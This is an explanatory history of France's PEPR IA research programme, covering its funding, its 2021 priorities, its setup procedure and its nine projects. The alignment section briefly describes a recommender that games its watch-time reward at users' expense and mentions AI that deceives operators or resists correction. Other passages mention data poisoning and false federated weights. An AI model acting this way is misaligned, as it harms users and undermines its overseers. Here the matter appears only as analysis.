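# The origins of PEPR IA, France's priority research programme in artificial intelligence

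## French AI policy and research funding before the programme, 2018 to autumn 2021

PEPR IA is a French public research programme on artificial intelligence with a budget of €73 million over six years. The acronym stands for *Programme et équipements prioritaires de recherche*, roughly "priority research programme and equipment". Three national research bodies, CEA, CNRS and Inria, lead it jointly. The government announced the programme in November 2021, as part of the second phase of a national AI strategy, and formally launched it on 25 March 2024.

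The strategy was more than three years old by the time of the announcement. Most of the funding in its first phase had also gone to research, but the state paid for institutes, research chairs, doctorates and a supercomputer, and largely let applicants propose what to work on. PEPR IA follows a later funding model, in which the government picks the subject first.

### The Villani report and the first phase

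In September 2017 the government asked Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, to develop a national AI strategy, according to his account in a hearing record published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. Villani held more than 300 hearings with experts and delivered the report, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle*, in March 2018. Among other things, it recommended creating interdisciplinary AI institutes across the country. According to Vie publique's *Le développement de l'intelligence artificielle*, these were meant to help public research compete with private companies that had almost unlimited resources.

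President Emmanuel Macron presented France's AI strategy on 29 March 2018 at the Collège de France in Paris and promised €1.5 billion of public money over his five-year term. That November, the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche set two research goals in *Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA* (2018), which were to keep France among the top five countries in AI worldwide and to make it the European leader in AI research.

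Macron's plan also covered open data, support for the industries AI would affect most, and ethics, but little of that happened in the first phase. In *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), the Cour des comptes, France's public auditor, found that the strategy had focused mainly on strengthening research from 2018 to 2022, and that about a third of Villani's recommendations had still largely not been carried out in 2025.

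The Ministère de l'Économie wrote in *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2021) that the first phase of the strategy was meant to keep scientific potential in France. Ministers put research first because they feared losing researchers to foreign competitors, who were taking a close interest in them. The ministry counted the French laboratories of Google, Facebook, DeepMind, Microsoft and others as proof of success. These laboratories did keep researchers in France, though they also hire from the same pool as the universities.

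The centrepiece was a network of four *instituts interdisciplinaires d'intelligence artificielle*, or 3IA institutes. In April 2019 an international jury chose PRAIRIE in Paris, 3IA Côte d'Azur in Nice, MIAI in Grenoble and ANITI in Toulouse. The state had set aside €100 million for the institutes in 2018 and expected co-financing from public institutions and companies to bring the total to €300 million. Together they hold 150 research chairs (posts that come with money for a team), ranging from 24 in Toulouse to 48 in Paris. Inria estimates that the network and its partners, most of them companies, brought together more than 500 researchers over four years.

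The ministry had planned another 40 chairs outside the institutes, for a total of 190, the figure the government gave in 2021. The Cour des comptes counts 43 outside the institutes, four of them co-funded by the defence innovation agency. Most of the chairs outside the institutes went to universities and schools in the Paris region that had no 3IA institute.

In 2018, the state aimed to double the number of doctoral students receiving support each year, from 250 to 500. The Ministère de l'Économie later claimed about 500 additional doctorates in all, but this total does not show whether the state met its annual target.

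Jean Zay, a supercomputer on the Saclay plateau south of Paris, opened in 2019 with a section reserved for AI. It started at 16 petaflops (16 million billion operations a second), compared with 200 for the American machine Summit and 25 and 22 for Swiss and Italian machines. Extensions in 2020 and 2022 brought it to 37 petaflops, but the Cour des comptes notes that requests exceeded the available capacity each time. Researchers who published their work openly could use it free of charge.

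In 2021, the largest project on Jean Zay was an attempt by a consortium led by the Franco-American start-up Hugging Face to build a large multilingual language model. The model, Bloom, performed about as well as GPT-3, OpenAI's model of the same period, but nobody turned it into a product like ChatGPT. The auditors blame the lack of a strong follow-up structure that could have brought in companies and money on the necessary scale.

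### What it cost

There are at least three figures for spending on the first phase. The state planned to spend €1,527 million. When the government announced the second phase in November 2021, it put the public contribution to the first at €1,342 million, plus €304 million from private sources. The auditors later calculated that €1,272 million of public money had been committed, but warned that this was an approximation.

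| € million of public money | Planned at the outset | Government count, 2021 | Auditors' count, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | 445 | 469 | 588 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 334 | 366 |
| Public services and data | 154 | 204 | 204 |
| Economy | 390 | 290 | 114 |
| Higher education (excluding doctorates) | 128 | 46 | 0 |
| Total | 1,527 | 1,342 | 1,272 |

The totals for 2021 and 2025 are fairly close, but the individual rows differ more. Research took nearly half of the auditors' total, while the economic measures fell to less than a third of the planned amount and the higher education measures no longer appeared. The Cour des comptes says the widest gaps arose because much of the money came from general funds, and officials could not say which part of it belonged to the AI strategy. Nobody had kept a rigorous record of what the state had planned, committed and paid. The auditors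 could not establish a reliable figure for private contributions.

### Who ran it

More than twenty bodies had a direct hand in steering or carrying out the first phase, often without a clear definition of their roles. Five of them matter for PEPR IA:

- CEA, the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique et aux énergies alternatives, is the state's nuclear and alternative energy research body and also works on electronics and software.
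- CNRS, the Centre national de la recherche scientifique, does research across all the sciences and operates Jean Zay.
- Inria is the national research institute for computer science and automation.
- ANR, the Agence nationale de la recherche, runs calls for projects, convenes the juries, signs the contracts and pays out the money.
- SGPI, the Secrétariat général pour l'investissement, manages the state's large investment programmes for the prime minister.

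In 2018 the research ministry also gave Inria the job of coordinating the national AI research programme, including the 3IA network. The Cour des comptes dates the appointment to June 2019, perhaps because a formal mandate followed the announcement. Inria had a stake in the network it coordinated, since it had originally put forward the Paris institute. It kept the coordinating role in the second phase, when it became one of the three leaders of PEPR IA.

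### What the auditors made of it

The most thorough evaluation of the research side was a mid-course review by the Cour des comptes, published in April 2023. It covered research and higher education, the parts of the strategy with most of the funding, as SCAI, Sorbonne University's AI centre, noted in *Report of the Cour des Comptes on the national research strategy* (2023). The review was fairly favourable, finding that the priority for research had kept France from falling behind and that the institutes and chairs had begun to give some structure to a field that French science had not previously treated as a discipline of its own.

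They also complained that the centres of excellence worked too little with one another, that the difference in mission between the 3IA institutes and the other centres was unclear, and that funding periods were too short to have much leverage. In their view, steering had also weakened over the years as officials stopped tracking their own indicators and did not replace them.

The Cour des comptes was more critical on some points in its 2025 report than it had been two years earlier. It objects to the succession of short-lived, one-off calls for projects, which risk scattering research instead of building it up. It also criticises the contest for the 3IA label. The jury gave more weight to the merits of each proposal than to the strength of the institution behind it, which may explain why Paris-Saclay, a major university in the field, was not selected. The institutes did not get properly under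 way until 2021, two years after their selection, and the field was moving so fast that their research plans risked becoming obsolete. Recruitment of researchers from abroad fell short of the government's hopes.

According to the Cour des comptes, the second phase of the national AI strategy began without a prior evaluation. In November 2021, ministers called the first phase a success in the same document that announced the second. The auditors' evaluation came seventeen months later, so PEPR IA cannot have been a response to their criticisms, although it addresses some of them, notably the one about scattered calls.

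### The investment programmes behind the money

The first phase drew on existing sources of money: ministry budgets, an innovation fund, a fund for modernising public services, and two of the *Programmes d'investissements d'avenir* (PIA), or "investments for the future". This let ministers announce measures quickly, without first creating new funding instruments. But it also made the future of the funding uncertain and the accounts hard to follow, problems the auditors later encountered.

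The PIAs go back to 2009, when a commission led by former prime ministers Alain Juppé and Michel Rocard drew up a list of long-term priorities for the state to finance by borrowing. Christian Charpy, a senior member of the Cour des comptes, testified that the state committed nearly €57 billion under the first three PIAs (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 33*, 2022). The first was by far the largest, as the second and third came to between €10 billion and €12 billion each. Much of the first consisted of endowments whose capital stayed with the Treasury, so the recipients could spend only the interest.

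A significant share of the programmes' funding went to research and higher education. Charpy considered the programmes broadly successful and said the existing evaluations showed a positive effect. But those evaluations were few and uneven, and the programmes had become permanent after starting as an exceptional response to the crisis of 2008 and 2009.

The fourth programme, PIA4, introduced acceleration strategies. Each of the roughly twenty strategies covers one sector or technology, such as hydrogen, quantum computing, cybersecurity or AI, and is meant to combine all the tools the state can apply to it, from subsidies and technical standards to research and training. The second phase of the AI strategy is one of them, which is why official documents also call it the acceleration phase.

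In October 2021 Macron announced France 2030, a national investment plan with €30 billion of new money. Including PIA4, the plan totals €54 billion, of which €40.5 billion is for priorities that the state sets and €13.5 billion is for general support to research, training and innovation. Charpy told the Assemblée nationale that the government had folded PIA4 into the post-pandemic recovery plan and the recovery plan into France 2030, and conceded that it could be hard to find one's way around these plans. The government charged PEPR IA's €73 million to PIA4 in November 2021. Later documents place the programme, with the same money, under France 2030.

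### What a PEPR is

Within France 2030, the PEPRs fund the most fundamental research. They cover levels 1 to 4 on the technology readiness scale, which engineers use to describe how far an idea is from working in practice. At level 1, someone has observed the basic principle. At level 2, there is an idea of how to apply it, and at level 3, an experiment has shown that the idea can work. At level 4, the components work together in a laboratory. Other funding covers levels 5 to 9, and at level 9 a system has been shown to work in real use.

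*Policy-design des PEPR des stratégies nationales* (Prades, Gruber and Zaparucha, 2025), an evaluation for ANR and SGPI, distinguishes two kinds of PEPR. Twenty-five PEPRs, with about €2 billion, belong to national strategies. They concern changes already under way in the economy or in technology, where a scientific obstacle remains. The state chooses their subjects, with the prime minister making the final decision, and appoints national research bodies to lead them. The exploratory PEPRs, with about €1 billion, concern changes that have barely begun. Scientists propose these in a competition judged by an international jury.

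PEPR IA is of the first kind. With €73 million, it is the sixth largest of the twenty-five, behind the programmes on quantum technologies, electronics, hydrogen, emerging infectious diseases and biotherapies. The "priority research programmes" of the third PIA were a forerunner of the format, and one of them had helped to pay for the 3IA institutes. Prades and colleagues see the PEPR format's national reach as new. Earlier instruments had mostly favoured particular sites or pieces of equipment, whereas a PEPR makes one or more research bodies responsible for organising a whole field across the country.

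In October 2021, the month France 2030 was announced, the prime minister announced a PEPR on digital technology and education, with €77 million planned. The state cancelled it after more than two years of preparatory work. According to the Cour des comptes, the cancellation set back the use of AI in French teaching by several years.

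## The second phase of the national AI strategy and its research priorities, November 2021

On 8 November 2021 Frédérique Vidal, the research minister, and Cédric O, the junior minister for digital affairs, presented the second phase of the national AI strategy. The Ministère de l'Économie titled its press dossier *Conquérir les talents et transformer notre potentiel scientifique en succès économiques* ("winning talent and turning our scientific potential into economic success"). Ministers believed the first phase had secured the research base. They now wanted more people with AI skills and more companies making money from AI. The dossier covers the new research programme in little more than a page.

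The phase had three objectives:

- raise the level of AI skills in the country;
- make France a leader in embedded, frugal and trustworthy AI;
- speed up the spread of AI through the economy.

The list at the front of the dossier omits frugal AI, which appears only in a second version of the list further on. The targets for 2025 were mostly economic, such as winning 10 to 15 per cent of the world market for embedded AI. None measured research results, though the closest were plans to recruit 15 leading foreign scientists by January 2024 and to fund 200 more doctorates a year.

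| € million | Public | Private | European | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and talent | 776 | 5 | – | 781 |
| Distributed and embedded AI | 265 | 310 | 60 | 635 |
| Spread of AI in the economy | 259 | 86 | 16 | 361 |
| Research programme | 134 | – | – | 134 |
| Trustworthy AI | 111 | 105 | 10 | 226 |
| Total | 1,545 | 506 | 86 | 2,137 |

Research received less than 9 per cent of the public money, compared with 35 per cent in the government's count for the first phase. The comparison slightly understates support for research, because the extra doctorates were counted under skills, which received nearly six times as much as research.

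The table adds up to €2,137 million, but the text of the dossier gives a total of €2.22 billion. The ministry does not explain the difference, which probably comes from PIA4, the state investment fund. PIA4's contribution is €557 million on one page and €648 million on another. Adding the missing €91 million to the table gives €2,228 million, or €2.22 billion when truncated. The press release of the same day, Ministère de l'Économie's *Nouvelle phase de la stratégie nationale d'intelligence artificielle* (2021), contains the same inconsistency. It gives PIA4's share as €557 million, then splits it into €228 million for 2021 and 2022 and €420 million for the next three years, a total of €648 million. Officials may have changed the later instalment without correcting every page.

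### The money for research

The €134 million for research combined €73 million from PIA4 and €61 million from ordinary budgets. The ministry's table put the whole amount under the PEPR name, but only the PIA4 money became PEPR IA. CEA's launch announcement, *Lancement du PEPR Intelligence artificielle* (2024), gives the budget as €73 million, as does the Cour des comptes in 2025. The lower figure therefore does not reflect a cut. The Cour's table covers only money from the investment plan, so it does not show whether ministries ever spent the other €61 million.

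The €73 million covered fundamental research as well as "pre-maturation" and "maturation", the work of bringing a laboratory result to the point where a company can develop it. Part of the money would fund chairs for about fifteen senior scientists from abroad under the Choose France scheme.

France 2030's own contribution to the second phase was €700 million, which the government reserved for training. PEPR IA therefore came under France 2030 only through the plan's merger with PIA4.

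### Embedded and frugal AI

The ministry set three research priorities: embedded and frugal AI, decentralised and trustworthy AI, and the mathematical foundations of AI.

Embedded AI runs inside a device, such as a car, a camera or a sensor, rather than in a data centre. A car that has to brake for a pedestrian cannot wait for an answer from a server, and it may have no connection. But the device has little memory, limited power and often no room for cooling. The ministry wanted research on nanoelectronic components, the software that runs on them, and the interface between the two.

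Frugal AI needs less data, less computing power or less energy. For example, a factory that wants to detect a rare defect may have only fifty photographs of it. Engineers can first train a model on a large general collection of images and then adjust it with those fifty.

Savings in memory and computing are easier to put into numbers. The largest language models grew from 100 million parameters in 2018 to 175 billion in 2020, according to the Commission européenne's *Plan coordonné dans le domaine de l'intelligence artificielle* (2021), the EU's revised plan for AI. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Storing 175 billion weights takes 700 gigabytes at 32 bits (4 bytes) each, but only 175 gigabytes at 8 bits each. The same change shrinks a model with 100 million weights from 400 megabytes to 100, which can determine whether it fits on a small device. But 8 bits can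 distinguish only 256 values, so software has to round every weight to one of them, and the model may make more mistakes. Researchers study how far they can round the weights and whether a different way of training can make up for the lost precision.

Smaller weights usually save energy too, because the chip moves less data between memory and processor. But compressing a model can take a lot of extra computation at the start. If compression uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours and then saves one watt-hour per use, it saves energy overall only after the model has been used a million times.

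Frugal AI and embedded AI overlap because a frugal model is easier to embed, but a model in a data centre can also be frugal.

### Distributed AI

The ministry's 2021 term "decentralised AI" became "distributed AI" in later documents. In the industrial part of the strategy, it is grouped with embedded AI and means moving computation out of the cloud and closer to the devices that produce the data. In the research part, ministers paired it with trustworthy AI and asked how decentralised systems could complement or replace the cloud.

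The link with trust is clearest when several organisations hold data that they cannot share. Suppose two hospitals want to train one model on both sets of patient records. A coordinator sends each of them the same starting model. Each hospital trains it on its own records and sends back only the new weights. The coordinator then averages the weights, counting each hospital in proportion to its number of patients:

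w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

If a hospital with 1,000 patients returns a value of 0.2 for a weight and one with 3,000 returns 0.6, the weight's new value is 0.5. The coordinator sends out the averaged model and the process repeats. Engineers call this federated learning.

The records stay where they are, but the weights can still reveal something about them. The ministry therefore also wanted faster development of techniques that protect data during joint training, and named five:

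- Secure multi-party computation can produce the average without showing the coordinator either hospital's weights.
- Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to calculate with data that remain encrypted.
- Zero-knowledge proofs let a hospital prove that it followed the agreed procedure without showing its records.
- Differential privacy adds random noise, so that the result barely depends on any one patient. More noise means better protection and a less accurate model.
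- Secure enclaves are sealed-off areas of a processor.

### Trustworthy AI

The ministry limited this research to critical and complex systems. A system is critical if its failure can kill people or do serious damage, as in an aircraft, a railway or a power grid. The research topics were generalisation, robustness, explainability, bias reduction, cybersecurity and the protection of sensitive data.

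Some systems for diagnosing cancer from images had learned to tell malignant from benign tumours by whether there was a ruler in the picture, according to the think tank Institut Montaigne's *Investir l'IA sûre et digne de confiance* (2023). In the training images, malignant tumours more often had a ruler beside them to measure their size. Such a system generalises badly and would fail in a clinic where nobody uses rulers. Explainability methods are meant to identify which parts of an image led to a diagnosis, so that a doctor could see that the system had relied on the ruler.

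A good average can mask bias. If a system misses 5 per cent of tumours in a group of 900 patients and 25 per cent in a group of 100, it misses only 7 per cent overall, but its miss rate is five times higher for the smaller group. Security is a separate problem because it involves an attacker, who might change a few pixels to reverse a diagnosis or slip wrongly labelled images into the training data.

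France had already funded work of this kind through Confiance.ai, a programme that grew out of a "grand challenge" the government chose in July 2018 on how to secure and certify systems that use AI and make them reliable. The programme had €45 million over four years, including €15 million of private money. Nine companies, including Airbus, Renault, Safran and Thales, started it with CEA, Inria and two technological research institutes, and the ministry expected about forty partners by the end of 2021. The programme aimed to produce a set of software tools for designing, testing and deploying trustworthy AI in industry.

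The Cour des comptes credits Confiance.ai with more than a hundred software components, at varying stages of maturity, and a white paper in October 2022. It also found that the grand challenges lost momentum when their coordinators left, and that nobody kept full records of the money and the results. The second phase was meant to test the tools in real conditions and build on them. The government said investment in trustworthy AI would rise from €45 million to €271 million, which appears to be the original €45 million plus the €226 million in the new budget.

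PEPR IA was to work on the scientific problems behind the tools that Confiance.ai built for engineers. CEA and Inria took part in both programmes.

### What the ministry meant by "alignment"

The ministry's list of trust topics begins with the alignment of a system's operation with "objective functions". In machine learning, an objective function is the formula that a system is trained to maximise or minimise, such as one that counts wrongly classified images. Read literally, the phrase refers to whether the finished system does what the formula rewards.

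CNRS read the French sentence more loosely. *Plan IA*, its slide deck for mathematicians, describes the topic as operation aligned with the goals of generalisation, robustness, explainability and less bias. On that reading, alignment means only that a system meets its engineering requirements, and is not a separate subject. The French allows both interpretations.

In AI safety, alignment usually means that a system pursues what people actually want, so a system can be misaligned because its objective is wrong. Institut Montaigne used the word this way in 2023, when it described alignment as correctly specifying the goals of increasingly capable systems, in the general interest. One of its examples of machine learning is a program that earns a reward whenever a user watches a recommended video to the end. Such a program could maximise its reward and still leave people with hours of viewing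 they regret, so it would be aligned in the ministry's literal sense but not in the AI safety sense.

The two meanings overlap. AI safety researchers also study systems whose training rewards one thing and produces another. The ruler case is a simple example, because the formula rewarded correct diagnoses but partly produced a ruler detector. Research on generalisation and interpretability helps with both problems. However, the ministry's list contains nothing about systems that deceive their operators or resist correction, which are central concerns in AI safety.

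### Mathematical foundations

The ministry devoted one sentence to the mathematics of AI, calling for deeper foundations and stronger links between mathematics and other disciplines. In slides on the programme, the mathematician Gabriel Peyré lists differential equations, numerical analysis, optimal control and optimal transport. Optimal transport is the study of the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another, such as one pile of sand into a pile of a different shape. In AI, it can measure how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones.

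Differential equations are useful because many neural networks work by small corrections. Each layer takes the output x of the layer before and adds a little to it:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + h f(xₖ)

Numerical analysts use the same formula to approximate the differential equation dx/dt = f(x), so they can apply what they already know about such equations to the network. For instance, if f changes at most L times as fast as its input, and the layers together cover a time T, then a small change in the input can grow by a factor of at most e^(LT), which is about 7.4 when LT = 2. Such a bound guarantees robustness, which testing on examples cannot do. But it may be too loose to be useful, since the factor is about 22,000 when LT = 10.

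### Why the government chose these subjects

Ministers called their approach an "investment thesis", and most of their reasons were economic. They argued that the largest technology companies had not yet taken the market for embedded AI. Market researchers expected sales of embedded AI chips to triple by 2025, to more than $50 billion. The European Commission estimated that 80 per cent of data processing took place in centralised clouds and 20 per cent locally, and that the ratio could reverse within five years. France had electronics research, as well as large companies in cars, defence, energy and telecoms that wanted the technology.

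To support its case for trustworthy AI, the ministry cited an estimate by the consultancy EY that nine industries worldwide were investing €80 billion in AI projects in 2021, including €52 billion in applications that required trust. The EU had also just proposed a law on AI with strict requirements for "high-risk" uses. Companies would need technical tools to meet these requirements, and ministers hoped that French suppliers would sell them.

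The main reason for prioritising frugal AI was the ecological transition. AI can help forecast renewable energy production or manage transport networks, but it also consumes energy. The government planned €120 million of demonstration projects, including €80 million of public money, in which local authorities would use energy-efficient AI for environmental purposes.

The government justified the whole strategy partly on grounds of sovereignty, as it wanted France to have its own digital technology and be able to innovate without depending on foreign suppliers. It also said it had aligned the strategy with the EU's coordinated plan on AI, especially on embedded AI and the ecological transition. In that plan, the European Commission wanted the EU to lead the world in trustworthy AI and had strengthened the environmental measures. The ministry expected the EU's research programme, Horizon Europe,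 to spend €2.6 billion on AI research between 2021 and 2027, and wanted French researchers to win a good share of it.

These are the reasons the government gave publicly, and they may be incomplete. When Prades and colleagues evaluated eight other PEPRs in 2025, they had to reconstruct how the state had chosen the subjects largely from press dossiers and interviews. They received no minutes of ministerial meetings or official versions of the strategies, and many of the officials had left their posts.

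The Cour des comptes gives a slightly different account. It describes the work on trust as a way to control the risk of *emballement*, of AI running out of control, mainly on the software side, and frugal embedded AI as a niche in which CEA and French industry had strengths. Its description of embedded AI fits the 2021 documents well, but its description of the work on trust fits them less closely. Ministers did write that automated systems could affect human lives and autonomy, and that AI needed a good level of control, but their examples were aircraft, driverless cars and certification. The auditors were writing in 2025, after public debate had turned to the dangers of much more powerful systems, which may have influenced their description.

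### Industrial and scientific aims

Industrial policy had the most influence on the choice of subjects. Embedded AI and trustworthy AI each had its own industrial budget line, and frugal AI had demonstration projects. According to CEA, Bruno Bonnell, the head of SGPI, which runs France 2030, said at the 2024 launch that the choice rested on competitive advantages that could make France a leader.

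Yet fundamental research was poorly suited to meeting the industrial targets. The government wanted a large share of the embedded AI market by 2025, but a PEPR funds work only as far as a laboratory demonstration. A separate call for industrial projects in embedded AI, which opened on the day of the announcement, was more likely to affect sales by then. The PEPR makes more sense as a longer-term bet that the same subjects would still matter in the 2030s.

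The scientific case for these research priorities was reasonable. Nobody in 2021 could give a general proof that a large neural network would behave safely in an aircraft, or say how little data a given task required. Antoine Petit, the head of CNRS, defended the programme at its launch by saying that today's innovations come from long-term research, and did not mention any market. Mathematical foundations had no product or sales forecast either, but the ministry put France's school of mathematics first among the country's strengths in AI.

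The subjects were also broad enough that a theorist and a chip designer could both work on frugality, and the ministry did not specify how much funding each should get. It left the scientific plan to CEA, CNRS and Inria, which were to write it together within weeks.

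## From mission letter to formal launch, December 2021 to March 2024

CEA, CNRS and Inria spent three months designing PEPR IA. The state first committed money to it nineteen months later, and the public launch followed five months after that. Comparable programmes took about as long, since they all go through the same procedure.

### How the state sets up a PEPR

Prades and colleagues, who evaluated the PEPRs for the consultancy Technopolis, pieced the procedure together from interviews and from the state's contract with ANR. It starts with the executive committee of France 2030, a group of senior officials under SGPI's chairmanship. The committee settles the subject and the budget, and picks the research bodies that will lead the programme. Six steps follow:

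1. SGPI and the research ministry send the heads of these bodies a mission letter, which states the objectives and asks for a detailed plan.
2. The research bodies, now called pilots, appoint programme directors, usually experienced researchers, who write the plan. This "framing document" has to compare French research with work abroad, set out a scientific vision, describe the first projects and their timetable, and propose a way of running the programme. The directors also have to consult universities and other research bodies.
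3. A committee of scientists who work abroad reviews the framing document, and the directors revise it.
4. The executive committee issues a letter validating the programme.
5. The prime minister approves the programme, and also has to approve each component: the first projects, any later calls, and the money for governance.
6. ANR signs the funding contracts, often at different times for different components.

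A PEPR can hold an open call, in which research teams compete, or set up a "targeted project", for which the pilots pick a leader in advance and write the specifications with that person. ANR then organises an expert assessment, SGPI gives its opinion and the prime minister decides. The state skips the competition to move quickly. According to SCAI's *PEPR IA* (2024), targeted projects also suit researchers who form a community around a well-defined theme, while calls can reach people who are more scattered. The first nine projects of PEPR IA are all targeted.

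### The mission letter and its date

The French government had named CEA, Inria and CNRS as leaders when it announced the programme on 8 November 2021. The mission letter reached them five weeks later. The fullest account of what happened next is LISN's *PEPR IA*, a page by a computer science laboratory at Paris-Saclay that shares a research team with Inria. It lists four objectives from the letter:

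- remove the scientific obstacles to frugal, embedded, distributed and trustworthy AI;
- draw on the French school of mathematics to open up new foundations for AI;
- make France more attractive to people with AI talent;
- prepare the way for French companies, especially start-ups, to deploy AI.

The scientific objectives repeat the priorities ministers had announced in November, so the pilots could choose projects only within those subjects. LISN sums up trustworthy AI as robustness, fairness, transparency and security, and omits the ministry's phrase about alignment with objective functions. The letter gave the pilots two months to design the programme.

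LISN dates the mission letter 14 December 2022, but the year must be 2021. LISN's own chronology says the pilots sent their reply to ANR in mid-March 2022, nine months before that date. Slides that CNRS prepared for mathematicians show that on 1 February 2022 the pilots were still putting the programme together and had to submit it by 14 February, exactly two months after 14 December 2021. The Cour des comptes also dates the start of the design work to late 2021.

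Other documents give different starting years because they count from different events. Prades and colleagues list the programme under 2021, the year of the announcement and the letter. CNRS's *National research programme Artificial intelligence (PEPR IA)* dates it from 2023 to 2029, which corresponds to the funding. The programme's event site, PEPR IA, uses the 2024 launch date.

| Date | Event |
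|---|---|
| 8 November 2021 | The government announces the programme |
| 14 December 2021 | CEA, CNRS and Inria receive the mission letter |
| Mid-March 2022 | The pilots submit the framing document and nine short proposals |
| Early summer 2022 | Independent experts approve them |
| Autumn 2022 | ANR approves them |
| March and April 2023 | The research teams submit full proposals |
| October 2023 | The state commits the first money, and contracts for all nine projects follow by the end of the year |
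| 25 March 2024 | CEA, CNRS and Inria formally launch the programme in Grenoble |

The programme's planned length increased from five years to six, while its budget stayed at €73 million. The five-year plan appears on an earlier CNRS page, *The 'Artificial Intelligence' acceleration PEPR*.

### Two months, 252 replies

The three programme directors were François Terrier for CEA, Jamal Atif for CNRS and Marc Schoenauer for Inria. Terrier still holds the post, while Massih-Reza Amini has since taken over from Atif and Karteek Alahari from Schoenauer.

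They had only two months, including the Christmas holidays, so they held what LISN calls an "express" national consultation. They worked through French AI researchers' existing networks, official or not. These included the 3IA institutes, the coordinators of unsuccessful bids for the 3IA label, and what LISN calls "self-proclaimed" AI institutes. Consulting the unsuccessful bidders was sensible, since they included strong universities such as Paris-Saclay.

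The directors received 252 replies, which five experts helped them review: Francis Bach, Gabriel Peyré, Ian O'Connor, Frédéric Pétrot and Patrick Sayd. Together they identified nine topics, and a consortium for each topic wrote a proposal of a few pages. On 1 February, two weeks before the deadline, CNRS had already told its mathematicians to expect about ten projects lasting four or five years. The pilots submitted everything a month after the deadline.

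At the 2024 launch, CEA described the process as open. Researchers across the country could indeed propose topics, but rival consortia never competed for the same topic, and a small group made the final choice. The only scientific criterion LISN mentions is that each topic needed a "critical mass" of researchers. This makes sense for a programme meant to organise a national community, but it also favours subjects in which France already has many researchers over emerging ones. The choice was not purely scientific, since LISN notes that the projects respect "delicate institutional and geographical balances".

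LISN attributes the autumn 2022 approval to ANR and does not mention the executive committee or the prime minister, who make the final decision in the standard procedure. Perhaps ANR was relaying their decision, or perhaps the political approval came only in 2023, once the full proposals were ready.

### The nine projects

The descriptions below follow slides on the programme by CNRS (2024).

| Theme | Project | Subject |
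|---|---|---|
| Frugal and embedded AI | SHARP | Theory and algorithms for frugal learning |
| | HOLIGRAIL | Training and compressing models to suit the hardware |
| | ADAPTING | Modular, adaptable electronic architectures for AI |
| | EMERGENCES | New models of computation close to the electronics |
| Trustworthy and distributed AI | FOUNDRY | Theory of robust and reliable learning |
| | CAUSALI-T-AI | Cause and effect in machine learning |
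| | SAIF | Formal verification of AI systems |
| | REDEEM | Decentralised, resilient and secure learning |
| Mathematical foundations | PDE-AI | Differential equations, numerical analysis, optimal control and optimal transport |

SHARP and HOLIGRAIL both aim to reduce the resources AI needs. For SHARP, Inria plans to train compact transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with almost no loss of performance. It also wants models that learn from small, unlabelled datasets. HOLIGRAIL focuses more on the chip. Inria's *HOLIGRAIL* argues that AI processors use much more power than they should, especially during training, and that researchers too often study the causes one at a time. The project combines shorter number formats with "structured sparsity", setting weights to zero in regular patterns. A network with half its weights at zero needs only half the multiplications,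 but the chip saves that work only if it can easily identify which ones to skip.

SAIF applies formal methods, a branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a specification. SAIF's *Safe AI through Formal Methods* (2023) sets three objectives: to specify what a system should do, to check that it does so, and to guide the design of new systems. Even specification is difficult. Nobody can write a formula for "pedestrian", so engineers cannot prove that a camera recognises every one. But they can require that a slight change in brightness never changes the system's output from "pedestrian" to "empty road", and then try to prove that the system meets this requirement.

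REDEEM studies alternatives to gathering everyone's data in one place. It starts with learning algorithms for settings without attackers, but it also has to deal with participants who misbehave, because in federated learning a single participant that sends back false weights can spoil the shared model. FOUNDRY works on the theory behind related problems, including attacks, corrupted data and conditions that change after training, while trying to preserve fairness and privacy.

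Only one project is devoted to mathematical foundations, which seems little for a subject that the mission letter made a separate objective, though SHARP and FOUNDRY are also largely theoretical and the pilots planned a further call for mathematicians. Hardware is well represented. Three of the four projects on frugal and embedded AI involve chips or the fit between chips and software, the area in which ministers had seen the best industrial prospects.

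### The money and the launch

CNRS divides the budget into about €43 million for the nine projects, €12 million for chairs and €12 million for later calls, a total of €67 million. The remaining €6 million probably pays for running the programme, events for researchers and the first steps towards commercial use, since LISN says the pilots set money aside for the last two.

The projects average a little under €5 million. With more than 50 teams taking part, each team gets at most about €860,000 on average, or roughly €140,000 a year over six years. That pays for a few junior researchers, and the programme spends much of its money on them. The teams plan to hire more than 150 doctoral students. More than half of these students will each have supervisors from two teams in the same project, which gives laboratories a practical reason to work together.

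Research began before the official launch in Grenoble. SAIF held its first meeting four months earlier, on 23 November 2023. At the launch, CEA said the programme would remove obstacles to the use of AI, produce breakthrough technologies and help make France and Europe leaders in strategic areas. The pilots also aimed to bring different disciplines together, attract talent from abroad, and look out for results that companies, especially start-ups and smaller firms, could use.

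The heads of the research bodies emphasised sovereignty more. François Jacq of CEA spoke of keeping control of the AI systems that will shape the world and preserving France's strategic autonomy. Bruno Sportisse of Inria called control over the development of AI critical for the economy and society. Bruno Bonnell of SGPI described the state as setting the direction and trusting researchers to advance the field. His description broadly fits how the pilots chose the projects, but it fits the timetable less well, since that depended heavily on the state.

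### Why it took so long

Prades and colleagues timed the same process in eight other PEPRs. On average, the directors took 4.6 months to write the framing document, review and revision took about 9 months, and political validation took another 6.6. The first contract usually followed about two months later, roughly 22 months after the mission letter. PEPR IA also took 22 months from the letter to its first funding, so its slow start was typical of these programmes.

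PEPR IA's time was distributed differently, as far as the stages can be compared. Its pilots wrote their plan in three months, and ANR approved it six to eight months later. Full proposals, revisions and contracts then took about another year. The programme did better than most in securing its governance contract, which pays for coordination. It had both this contract and its first project contract by the end of 2023, whereas in the eight other PEPRs the governance contract came on average 10.6 months after the first project contract.

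The Cour des comptes puts the delay at nearly two years, counting from the announcement in November 2021, and considers it excessive. It blames the complicated governance of France 2030. Both the executive committee and the prime minister must approve any investment above €15 million, which alone takes several months. Officials also liked to have political confirmation at annual events such as VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris.

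The auditors accept that part of the delay had a better reason. The state wanted a rigorous assessment, so officials sent proposals back several times to improve their quality and their fit with the strategy. LISN also mentions a few rounds of revision between the full proposals and the contracts. The revisions probably improved the projects, but neither source gives an example, so it is hard to say whether the gain was worth the wait. Revision also explains little of the time files spent waiting for a signature.

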